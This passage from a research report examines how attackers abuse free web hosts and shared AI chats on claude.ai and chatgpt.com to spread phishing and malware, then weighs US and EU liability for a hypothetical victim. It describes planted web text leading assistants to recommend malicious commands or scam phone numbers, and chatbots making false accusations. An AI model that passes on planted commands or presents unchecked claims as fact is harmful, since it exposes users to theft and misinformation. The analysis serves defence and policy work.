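| Twitter or Facebook removed the post | 23% | 10 h 25 min | 51% | 3 h 41 min |

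The times in the table cover only pages somebody eventually caught, so the typical page on a free host lasted much longer. The 18% for Safe Browsing looks doubtful because the study's separate results for each host average about 45%, though that is still far below 74%.

The researchers used software to identify the pages. In tests, about 4% of the pages it flagged were harmless, which is too few to explain the difference.

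Part of the explanation is that filters assessed the host. Many filters treat a new domain as a warning sign, but the hosted phishing pages the team had checked by hand had a median domain age of 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for phishing pages on attackers' own domains. A phishing page on Google Sites had the same security certificate as YouTube.

The pages were also hard to find through search engines. In an earlier sample from the same free services, 45% of pages carried an instruction to search engines not to list them, and Google had indexed only 4%. Some anti-phishing programs look for new pages in search results, so they would have missed nearly all of these. Shared Claude chats carry the same instruction, which hides malicious chats from anyone looking for them in search results.

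A separate subdomain for each user didn't guarantee better detection. Safe Browsing listed 58% of the phishing pages on github.io but only 22% of those on Blogspot, Google's blogging service, although both domains are on the Public Suffix List. It listed 25% of those on Google Sites, where all sites share one domain. The Public Suffix List lets a filter treat each user's subdomain separately, but someone still has to find the phishing pages. Google was best placed to find those on Blogspot and Google Sites because it owned both services as well as Safe Browsing.

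### Why some hosts removed more than others

Saha Roy and colleagues reported every page to its host, with a screenshot and the name of the organisation the page imitated. Wix removed 65% of its pages, and Weebly and 000webhost each removed 59%. Their median removal times ranged from 45 minutes to just over two hours. Google Sites, SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing service), Blogspot and github.io each removed less than 10%.

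The faster hosts answered most reports, followed up, and deleted the attackers' accounts as well as the pages. GitHub acknowledged 37% of the reports about its pages but didn't follow up with a resolution. Company size doesn't explain the difference in speed, since Google and Microsoft could afford more moderators than Weebly.

GitHub had done much better in 2019. Proofpoint called it "extremely responsive" after it took down all the phishing accounts named in a public blog post. But a company may act faster when a well-known security firm is about to embarrass it. If AI providers do the same, the removals that security companies describe are weak evidence of how providers handle reports from ordinary users.

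Anthropic took 16 hours to remove the fake Homebrew guide after AdGuard reported it. That would have been slow for Weebly or Wix but faster than GitHub's median of more than 20 hours. One case can't show how quickly Anthropic usually acts, and no comparable study has covered Anthropic or OpenAI.

Some attackers had already made their pages look harmless by keeping the harmful content on other websites. About 24% of the phishing pages on Google Sites had no password form, only a button leading to a phishing page elsewhere. More than half of the phishing pages on SharePoint led to malicious downloads on other websites. The fake outage notice on ChatGPT worked the same way three years later, so OpenAI had precedents to learn from.

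Attackers also used code to hide the banner that free website builders put on their users' pages. A warning label is therefore dependable only if the host places it outside the part of the page the user controls.

### Discord's expiring links

The chat service Discord gave every uploaded file a permanent link that also worked outside Discord, and attackers used this as free storage for malware. The security company Trellix said it had found about 10,000 malware samples there, according to gHacks' *Discord makes file links temporary to fight abuse*.

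In 2023, Discord announced that these file links would expire after 24 hours. SC Media's *Discord seeks to combat malware with temporary file links* reports that each link would carry an expiry time and a unique signature. Discord's app would renew links automatically, so people using them in a conversation would notice no change, but links posted on other websites would stop working.

This control burdens honest users very little because it limits the use of Discord as a public file server while still letting people share files in a conversation. It should also hinder malware that downloads further parts weeks after the first infection. But it does little against an email that the victim opens the same day, and an attacker can upload the file again. Both articles appeared when Discord announced the change, so neither has data on its effect.

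Expiring links would probably do less for shared chats, because attackers use advertisements to bring people to these chats quickly. The Homebrew guide may have had about 10,000 views in the 16 hours before Anthropic removed it, so a 24-hour limit would not have prevented those views. The attackers could also have published a new copy each day and changed the link in the ad. A limit would still remove malicious chats that nobody had reported.

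### Attackers moved to other hosts

Google eventually reduced phishing on Blogspot. *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), by the consulting firm Interisle, reports nearly two million phishing attacks of all kinds from May 2024 to April 2025. The total had risen by more than 180% since 2021, but the number hosted on free subdomains fell substantially in those 12 months. Domain Name Wire's *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025) attributes the fall to Google's action on domains such as blogspot.com. Over the same period, phishing increased on two other website services' domains, webflow.io and vercel.app.

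A year later, phishing on free and cheap hosts was growing again, apparently because attackers were using other providers' subdomains much more. Interisle's *Press Room* reports a 56% increase in phishing attacks overall in October 2026. The total might have been higher without Google's effort, but one host can clean up its own service without much reducing the number of attacks on the public.

Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* lists Cloudflare's pages.dev and Microsoft's windows.net as examples of the domains phishers look for. Many employers trust every address on such domains because blocking them would also block services their staff need. Employers are reluctant to block AI platforms for the same reason.

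GitHub remains a target too. Of the phishing and malware campaigns that Cofense, an email security company, recorded on GitHub and GitLab from 2021 to 2025, 95% were on GitHub and 45% took place in 2025. Cofense counts what it sees in its own work, so part of the rise could come from more customers or better detection. Malimban also writes that GitHub can take around two weeks to remove a project after a user reports it.

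Attackers now mostly use github.io for pages that steal passwords, and github.com and githubusercontent.com for malware files. GitHub's 2013 move couldn't keep malware off github.com, because the service exists to store other people's files there.

Attackers have also hidden lures in the emails that GitHub automatically sends about changes to a project, according to Brown, writing for Cisco's security research group Talos. On 17 February 2026, about 2.9% of the GitHub emails that Talos observed were probably part of this abuse. GitHub really did send the emails, so checking the sender would have revealed nothing wrong. Anthropic's email invitations to shared Claude chats could be abused the same way.

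### Which lessons carry over to AI platforms

Moving users' pages to a separate domain would probably help AI platforms more than it helped most older hosts. Many attackers in 2026 posed as the AI company itself, for example with a copy of Anthropic's download page or a ChatGPT outage notice. These pages depended on the company's real domain, as the imagined account-security.github.com did. The attackers who replaced their GitLab Pages sites with shared chats on claude.ai in May 2026 apparently saw the advantage of the real domain too. A separate domain would do less against attacks such as a malicious guide to clearing disk space, where the provider's name matters less.

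To get the full benefit, the AI company would have to give each user a subdomain and add the new domain to the Public Suffix List. A single domain for everyone's pages would let an employer block those pages without blocking the assistant, but filters still couldn't treat each user's pages separately. The domain should also leave out the company's brand, because people could easily mistake an address containing "claude" or "chatgpt" for an official one.

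None of this helps when an assistant gives the bad advice in its own answer, as happened to Rivlin. A custom GPT is a partial exception, because OpenAI could move its page to another domain, but the model writes each reply.

The older hosts also knew less about what their users were doing. GitHub receives a finished file and often can't tell whether a login page is genuine. If the file is a password-protected archive, GitHub can't look inside. An AI provider has the conversation that produced the page, and sometimes its own model's warning, as in Moonlock's test, so it can act sooner and has a weaker excuse when it doesn't. This advantage shrinks if the attacker writes the page elsewhere and pastes it in.

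But the difference between the two kinds of company is shrinking. Vercel, one of the hosts where phishing increased, also offers v0, an AI tool that builds websites from a description. According to Interisle, phishers use it to make nearly identical copies of well-known brands' pages, with working login forms. When they publish these pages on vercel.app, Vercel has both generated and hosted them, much as Anthropic probably generated and hosted the copy of its own download page.

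## Who would be liable in the United States

Suppose Ruth, who lives in California, wants to free up space on her Mac. She finds a shared chat on an AI company's website, pastes the command it recommends and loses $20,000 in cryptocurrency. In a second scenario, she asks her own assistant instead. It reads a web page that an attacker has prepared and gives her the same command, and she loses the same amount. She can't find the thief in either case, so she sues the AI provider.

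The leading American rulings on chatbots concern false accusations and suicides, not malware. Ruth's lawyers would therefore have to argue by analogy that federal law doesn't block her suit and that state law gives her a claim.

### Section 230 and the question of who created the content

Section 230, the main American hosting exemption, dates from 1996 and bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". In the usual example, which the magazine Reason gives, someone who defames a person on Facebook is responsible for it and Meta isn't. Unlike the European exemption, Section 230 doesn't require the host to remove content after a complaint. The fake Homebrew guide of February 2026 stayed up for 16 hours. If Anthropic was only its host, it could have left the guide up for longer without losing its protection.

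An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the content, so a service and its user can both be providers of the same content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's internet law blog, reports that the data broker LiveRamp lost its protection because it was partly responsible for creating the dossiers it sold.

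Courts decide whether a service has crossed this line by asking whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A website does so if it inserts the false accusation that makes a post libellous, but not if it corrects the spelling in a post that was already libellous.

Lawyers disagree about how Section 230 applies to chatbots. According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, Congress wanted to protect companies that pass on other people's messages, but AI companies are responsible for what their own systems generate. The opposing argument is that a model writes only when a user prompts it, and that it works from text other people wrote. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* places AI search tools between these positions, since they select and rewrite information but aren't full authors.

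The rulings so far are also mixed. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a platform could use generative AI to moderate posts without losing Section 230 protection. But in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the same court found that a platform might lose that protection by using AI to improve advertisements. The court didn't set a fixed rule in either case.

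*Bouck* won't settle the question soon. The court found that the parties disagreed on facts that would determine whether Meta's contribution to the ads was material, and resolving that dispute would have required evidence. But in June, the court dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog. The March ruling could still matter if Ruth sued Google over the ad that led her to the shared chat. Section 230 would normally protect Google because an advertiser wrote the ad, but the protection would be less certain if Google's AI had rewritten it.

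### A chat that an attacker dictated

A shared chat falls between a user's post and a provider's own statement. The attacker chose the message to Ruth, the model may have worded it, and the provider displayed it.

If the attacker typed out a guide and got the model to repeat it, as Moonlock believes happened with the Claude chats, the attacker supplied the harmful information and the model only copied it. Section 230 would probably protect the provider in that case, as it would if the page had only pulled in text from another website.

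A court's decision is harder to predict if the attacker supplied the command and the model wrote the guide around it. The provider could argue that only the command did any damage. Ruth could reply that she would never have pasted an unexplained line of code, and that the model wrote the assurance that it was safe. *Bouck* gives her some support, because in that case too a company's AI had allegedly improved somebody else's text. But the provider has the better argument, because without the attacker's command the guide would have been ordinary advice about a full disk.

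Ruth may have a stronger case over text that the provider wrote itself, such as the Anthropic notice that included the attacker's chosen name, "Apple Support". Anthropic could answer that every website displays the names its users choose, but most websites don't put an unchecked name into a safety notice.

Lawsuits over sexual images made with xAI's Grok may show how courts treat output that one user requested and that harmed someone else. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into sexual images. Miller (2026) reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the case could test Section 230. A separate proposed class action was still held up in the summer over where it should be heard, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A ruling against xAI would help Ruth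 only partly, because Grok allegedly created the harmful part of the image, whereas Ruth's attacker supplied the harmful command.

Ruth may not know how much the model wrote until the provider hands over the attacker's conversation. She can usually demand the conversation only if her suit survives the provider's motion to dismiss. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) suggests that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at that stage.

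If Ruth got that far in a federal court in California, the provider could no longer appeal immediately. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company must wait to appeal if a judge rejects its Section 230 defence early in a case. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises the decision because even platforms that eventually win will face long and costly suits. Such suits are a real burden on small websites. The delay would let Ruth get the provider's records, and perhaps a settlement offer, before an appeals court could stop her case.

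### An answer from Ruth's own assistant

The provider's model wrote the answer that gave Ruth the command, so the provider is not hosting a user's post. To use Section 230, the provider would have to argue that the information still came from the attacker's web page.

That argument is stronger here than when a model makes something up. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the complaint states that none of the pages Google cited contained the false information. If so, Google can't easily blame another "information content provider", whereas Ruth's provider could blame the attacker, who wrote the harmful text.

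An assistant that quoted the attacker's page and linked to it would be acting roughly like a search engine. But assistants often do more than quote, as when one presented a scammer's phone number as Emirates' official line. If Ruth's assistant chose the attacker's command from everything it had read and told her the command was safe, it arguably contributed the part that misled her. A court would therefore be less likely to apply Section 230 to this answer than to the shared chat.

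*Wolf River* hasn't settled the point. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. He didn't consider whether Google was liable.

Google also left Section 230 out of its motion to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots falsely linked him to sexual assaults and other crimes, and kept doing so after he complained. Google's three arguments concerned whether anyone had received the statements, whether Google had acted with malice and whether Starbuck had suffered damage. For that motion only, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google may have had tactical reasons for leaving out Section 230, so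 the omission doesn't prove that the company thinks the law fails to cover its chatbots.

### Bad instructions and the mushroom book

If Section 230 did not bar Ruth's suit, she would still have to prove a claim. The obvious one is that the provider gave her harmful instructions, and the main precedent against it is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

The plaintiffs in *Winter* used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

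The court rejected every claim. It held that product liability law applies to physical things, not to the ideas in a book, because the fear of paying for any mistake would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check its books for accuracy. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule for books that give instructions on dangerous activities, but the court didn't see how to separate them from books that give other advice.

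*Winter* is a serious obstacle to a suit over the shared chat, especially if the attacker wrote the guide, because the provider then resembles Putnam, the publisher in that case. It doesn't help Ruth that the page consisted of instructions.

The court's reason for not requiring a warning fits AI providers less well. The plaintiffs argued that Putnam should at least have printed one, and the court replied that a publisher would have to investigate the whole book to know what to warn about. In Moonlock's test, Claude flagged the scam without any human investigation. A judge who knew this might be less worried about the burden of checking.

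*Winter* was about publishers, but when the assistant answers Ruth directly, the provider is closer to an author. The court also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. Ruth's assistant explains things in words, as a book does, but she was using it like a chart, to complete a particular task on her own computer.

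A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI raises the same question with a more serious injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT's dangerous medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Like the mushroom hunters, he says he relied on bad information and nearly died. If a court allows his claim, it will have to explain why a chatbot's advice differs from a book's.

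### What Good Housekeeping's seal can and can't do for Ruth

Ruth could also argue that the provider's reputation lent credibility to a harmful command. The closest precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969). Hanberry slipped on her kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day. The shoes carried the seal of Hearst's magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

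The court held that Hearst had "in effect loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes and so had to take ordinary care before issuing its seal. Hanberry could sue for negligent misrepresentation, though not under the stricter rules that apply to manufacturers and sellers. The court was ruling only on whether she had a claim, and she still had to prove that the shoes were dangerous.

The phrase about reputation describes laundered trust well, but the facts of the Hearst case are different. Hearst took money for the seal, used it to encourage people to buy and claimed to have checked the product. OpenAI and Anthropic made no such claim about shared chats, and a web address doesn't certify that somebody has checked the page. Anthropic even labels public artifacts "unverified".

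California courts have also kept *Hanberry* narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a magazine over a product it had advertised. The court called *Hanberry* "easily distinguishable" and noted that no other reported California decision had held a publisher liable for an advertised product. So *Hanberry* probably wouldn't make a provider liable just because a malicious chat appeared on its domain.

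The assistant's direct answer is a better fit for negligent misrepresentation, because the provider's own product recommended a particular command to Ruth as safe. The California Court of Appeal's *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), which concerned a motel listed in a guidebook, defines negligent misrepresentation as making a false statement that one honestly believes without reasonable grounds. Because it is odd to ask what a model honestly believes, a court would more likely ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for letting its model give assurances about commands found on the web.

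Even then, Ruth lost money, whereas Hanberry was physically injured. The court in *Hanberry* relied on a rule about false information that causes physical harm, and the California Supreme Court has since cited the case for that rule. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a customer who sued over an allegedly false certificate that chickens had been humanely raised. That customer couldn't use *Hanberry* because nobody had been physically hurt.

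California has a separate rule for financial losses, but it covers information given for a business purpose and protects only a limited group, mainly the people the information was meant for. Ruth could argue that her assistant's answer was meant for her, but she would have more trouble fitting a question about her home computer under a business rule. Extending the rule to every stranger who opens a shared chat would be harder still. Someone who asked the assistant about a work laptop, and whose employer was then robbed, might have a better claim.

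### Treating the assistant as a defective product

Ruth wouldn't have to prove carelessness in a product-defect claim. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every precaution.

The most important AI ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with a chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that software can't be a product, but a federal court in Florida rejected that argument on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend in which courts look at how a system works and how its makers designed it, rather than only at whether it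 is a physical object.

The court in *Garcia* allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In July 2025, the judge refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court ruling like this one.

Ruth would do best to criticise the product's design rather than the wording of the advice, because *Winter* still protects ideas and expression. In the shared-chat case, she could point to display names that nobody checks, or to a Share button that works even after the model has identified a scam. In the case involving her own assistant, she could argue that it should never present a command from an unknown website without a warning.

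She could borrow an argument from the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a suicide. They contend that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Most people would expect their assistant not to hand them malware, but it is less obvious what they would expect from a stranger's chat.

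*Raine* is now one of a group of suits that California is handling together. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a Superior Court order of 3 February, lists at least nine. Decisions in these suits could influence how California judges treat Ruth's claim, although most of the plaintiffs allege much more serious injuries than hers. Product liability law doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so even a helpful ruling might not get Ruth her $20,000 back.

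Basing a claim on the design doesn't guarantee a way around Section 230 either. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked a judge to overturn a verdict for a young woman, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to Meta's platforms. A provider could similarly argue that Ruth's complaint was really about the attacker's command. That argument would be stronger for the shared chat than for the assistant's answer.

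### The thief's crime and Ruth's own mistake

Ruth could also claim ordinary negligence, if the provider owed her a duty of care. *Hanberry* lists factors that California courts consider when the parties have no contract. They include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how much moral blame the defendant deserves and whether liability would help prevent future harm.

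Ruth has the stronger argument on foreseeability, because Huntress and Kaspersky described malicious shared chats in December 2025 and Tas warned OpenAI about fake pages the next month. The connection between the provider's conduct and the harm is weaker in the shared-chat case, because the attacker, an advertisement and Ruth's decision to paste the command all came between the two. Much less comes between them when her assistant gives her the command.

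Any provider would also argue that the thief's crime was the real cause of the loss. Courts often accept this argument if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the crime. OpenAI is making a similar argument in a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it couldn't have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

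OpenAI would find it harder to say this about Ruth's loss. By 2026, a hidden download command in an advertised chat was a familiar sign of malware, whereas it may be impossible to guess what one user is planning.

In April 2026, a federal judge let another suit over a user's violence go ahead. It concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge was deciding whether to wait for related cases in state court. The ruling is therefore little guide to whether a user's crime relieves the provider of liability.

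California law reduces a plaintiff's damages by her share of the fault, so a jury could award Ruth less because she pasted a command she didn't understand. The reduction might be smaller if her own assistant had recommended the command.

### Warnings and terms of use

Providers could point out that they warn users about mistakes. Such a warning helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives two reasons: ChatGPT had warned that it sometimes produces inaccurate information, and the user who received the statement admitted he hadn't believed it.

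Ruth is in a stronger position than Walters because she believed what she read and acted on it. The warnings also matter less in her case, because a user who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would expect a wrong date or an unhelpful step, not a command that a criminal may have supplied.

In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams also refused to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of what they said and whether the relevant users had seen them. A provider that relied on a notice above a shared chat would likewise need to show what the notice said and that Ruth had seen it. If the notice was the one naming Apple Support, it could hurt the provider's defense more than help it.

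Terms of use are a separate matter because they are a contract. If Ruth opened the shared chat without an account, she may never have accepted any terms there. But she must have accepted some to use her own assistant, and a clause limiting the provider's liability could reduce or end her claim. Hearst made a similar argument in *Hanberry*, where its seal promised only a replacement or refund. The court held that this didn't limit a claim for personal injury. A judge might be more willing to enforce such a limit against someone who had agreed to it and lost only money.

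So Ruth would probably lose a suit over the shared chat because of either Section 230 or *Winter*. She would have a better chance with a suit over her assistant's answer, but it could still fail because her loss was financial.

### Bills and suits by the states

Congress could settle the dispute over Section 230. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove the section's protection for claims involving generative AI, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill was worded so broadly that it would probably have removed protection for the shared chat as well as the assistant's answer. In 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and so settle the question raised in *Garcia* nationwide.

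California already has a narrower law. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of AI systems from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This wouldn't help Ruth much, because her provider would argue that the thief caused the harm.

A Florida proposal could help victims like her more. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the state's attorney general wants companies whose chatbots participate in crimes to face heavy fines, pay victims and submit to outside monitoring. A chatbot that wrote a malicious guide for an attacker might well count as participating, but this is more doubtful for one that only repeated a planted command. Section 230 would still override any conflicting state law.

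States can also sue under laws they already have. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. A state might also be a more realistic plaintiff than Ruth in a malware case. Few lawyers would spend years arguing unsettled law to recover $20,000, but an attorney general could sue over every similar loss in the state.

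## Who would be liable in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Suppose Ruth lives in Munich instead of California. An AI company that hosts a malicious page has less protection there than under Section 230, because the European exemption ends once the company knows about the page. German courts have begun to treat AI answers as the provider's own statements. But European courts are as reluctant as American courts to award compensation for a purely financial loss, so she might still not get her money back.

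### From publication to removal

The hosting exemption is in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. The exemption applies only while the company doesn't know that the user's content is illegal. If a victim claims damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must remove or block the content "expeditiously", but the DSA sets no specific deadline.

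The provider is probably not liable on the day an attacker publishes a fake guide. It may well know that attackers abuse shared chats, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that this kind of general awareness isn't enough. The provider has to know about the particular page.

The outcome is less clear if the provider's own model recognised the scam, as Claude did in Moonlock's test. Ruth could argue that the provider's system had all the facts. The provider could reply that no employee saw the warning, and that it shouldn't lose its protection for building a model that detects scams. Article 7 partly supports this reply, because it lets hosts voluntarily look for illegal content without losing the exemption, but it doesn't excuse a host that finds such content and leaves it up.

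Article 16 requires hosts to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. If a report identifies the page and would let a diligent host see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about it.

Suppose Ruth had followed the fake Homebrew guide, which stayed up for 16 hours after AdGuard's report. Anthropic would probably have kept its exemption if she had pasted the command before the report, but if she had pasted it 15 hours afterwards, she could argue that Anthropic had been too slow.

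Under Article 22, national regulators can name expert organisations as trusted flaggers, and online platforms must give their reports priority. A security company could apply if it is independent of the platforms. However, this duty doesn't cover a host for which publishing to the public is only a minor feature, and OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that sharing is a minor feature of an assistant.

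Article 8 forbids governments and courts from making a host monitor everything its users store, but they can still order more specific measures. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order the removal of copies of an illegal post, including versions with the same message in slightly different words. A similar order could cover near-identical copies of a malicious guide, like the one AdGuard found still online after Anthropic had removed the first.

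A provider that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable, because Ruth still needs a legal basis for her claim. In Germany, the main rule on negligence protects health, property and similar rights, but not money as such. Under the Civil Code, people who give advice also don't have to pay for the consequences of following it, unless a contract or another law makes them responsible.

Ruth's best argument over the shared chat may rest on Article 54 of the DSA, which lets users seek compensation for "any damage or loss" that a provider caused by breaking its duties under the Act, including the duty to handle reports promptly and carefully. That duty would help only people who pasted the command after somebody had reported the page. Courts have had little chance to decide how far the right to compensation extends.

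### What ChatGPT's designation adds

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties once the European Commission designates them. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the total number of designated services at 28. Claude was not one of them. Grok had no designation of its own, but it already faced an investigation under the DSA, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

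By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including the spread of illegal content. It must also pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global revenue if it fails to comply.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT this covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use the search function are only part of ChatGPT's audience. They suggest that OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system".

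False phone numbers that ChatGPT finds on the web clearly fall within the search function. It is less clear that shared chats do, because each is a stored page and opening it doesn't trigger a search. OpenAI would still be unwise to leave shared chats out of its assessment after a year of reported attacks.

The designation won't compensate Ruth, but it could produce better evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. These researchers could ask how many malicious chats OpenAI has removed and how long each had been online, figures that security companies can't see from outside.

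### The marketplace rule that resembles laundered trust

Article 6(3) of the DSA denies the hosting exemption to a marketplace that presents information in a way that would lead an average consumer to think it came from the marketplace itself. This is very close to the idea of laundered trust, because the test depends on how the page looks to a reader. By that test, Anthropic would probably lose the exemption for a copy of its download page on claude.ai, and OpenAI would probably lose it for a ChatGPT outage notice on chatgpt.com.

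The rule is too narrow to help Ruth, though. It applies only to platforms where consumers can buy from traders, and only to liability under consumer protection law. Legislators were thinking of shoppers who believe they are buying from a well-known marketplace when the seller is a stranger. The DSA's examples include a marketplace that hides the seller's identity or sells the seller's product under its own name. Ruth bought nothing, and the thief who wrote the free guide she read was not a trader.

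The limit has a sensible basis, since a shopper needs to know who the seller is to demand a refund, and the marketplace usually earns money from the sale. But the reader of a fake download page is misled in the same way, often with worse results, and the AI company controls the page's design just as a marketplace does. Extending Article 6(3) to any host that makes a stranger's page look like its own would cover the copied download page fairly well. It would help less with the disk-cleaning guides, where a notice at least identified the page as somebody's chat.

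German courts already apply a similar test to websites in general. They hold an operator liable for a user's content as its own if a reasonable user would think the operator had visibly taken responsibility for it, though they apply this test cautiously. For a shared chat, a notice that it is a copy of someone's conversation would help the provider avoid liability, but a notice naming "Apple Support" as the other party might not.

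### German rulings on Grok and Google

The hosting exemption doesn't apply if the harmful words are the provider's own statement. The Hamburg regional court reached that result on 23 September 2025 in a case about Grok, which had posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI gave the court no evidence to the contrary.

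In LG Hamburg (2025), the court banned xAI from repeating the claim. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on the Grok account, even though an AI had written them. The court thought users would give the statements particular weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts. The order is short and temporary, but its reasoning would also fit the replies in which Grok repeated scammers' links on X that same summer, since xAI presented those on a Grok account too.

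The Munich regional court gave much fuller reasons in LG München I (2026), its judgment of 28 May on Google's AI Overviews. When someone searched for a German publishing house and the word for "scam", Google's overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dishonest business practices. The overview had mixed in accusations against unrelated companies, and none of the pages it linked to connected them with the publisher.

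Google argued that the links showed readers the overview's sources and that people know they should check AI answers. The court replied that readers' ability to check a false statement doesn't relieve whoever made it of liability. The overview made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to doubt it. The court added that Google could hardly praise the feature as useful if everyone had to read all the links.

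The court also found that the DSA's hosting exemption didn't apply, because Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, and the overview had its own wording and structure. German law treats ordinary search engines leniently because people couldn't use the internet without them, but the court saw no such need for AI summaries.

The publisher's lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026, and Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address. They sent the complaint again through Google's online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. The court left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, because Google had received one and still hadn't compared the overview with its sources.

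In June, Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). It maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

That defence was weak in Munich, where the court relied "above all" on the fact that the overview said things its sources didn't. It would be stronger for planted text. The false cruise-line number that Rivlin called, for example, probably did appear on the pages Google had read. The court also thought that Google could catch mistakes by comparing an overview with its sources, but this wouldn't expose a lie that scammers had planted in the sources. However, if Google's answer calls a number official in its own words, much of the court's reasoning still applies.

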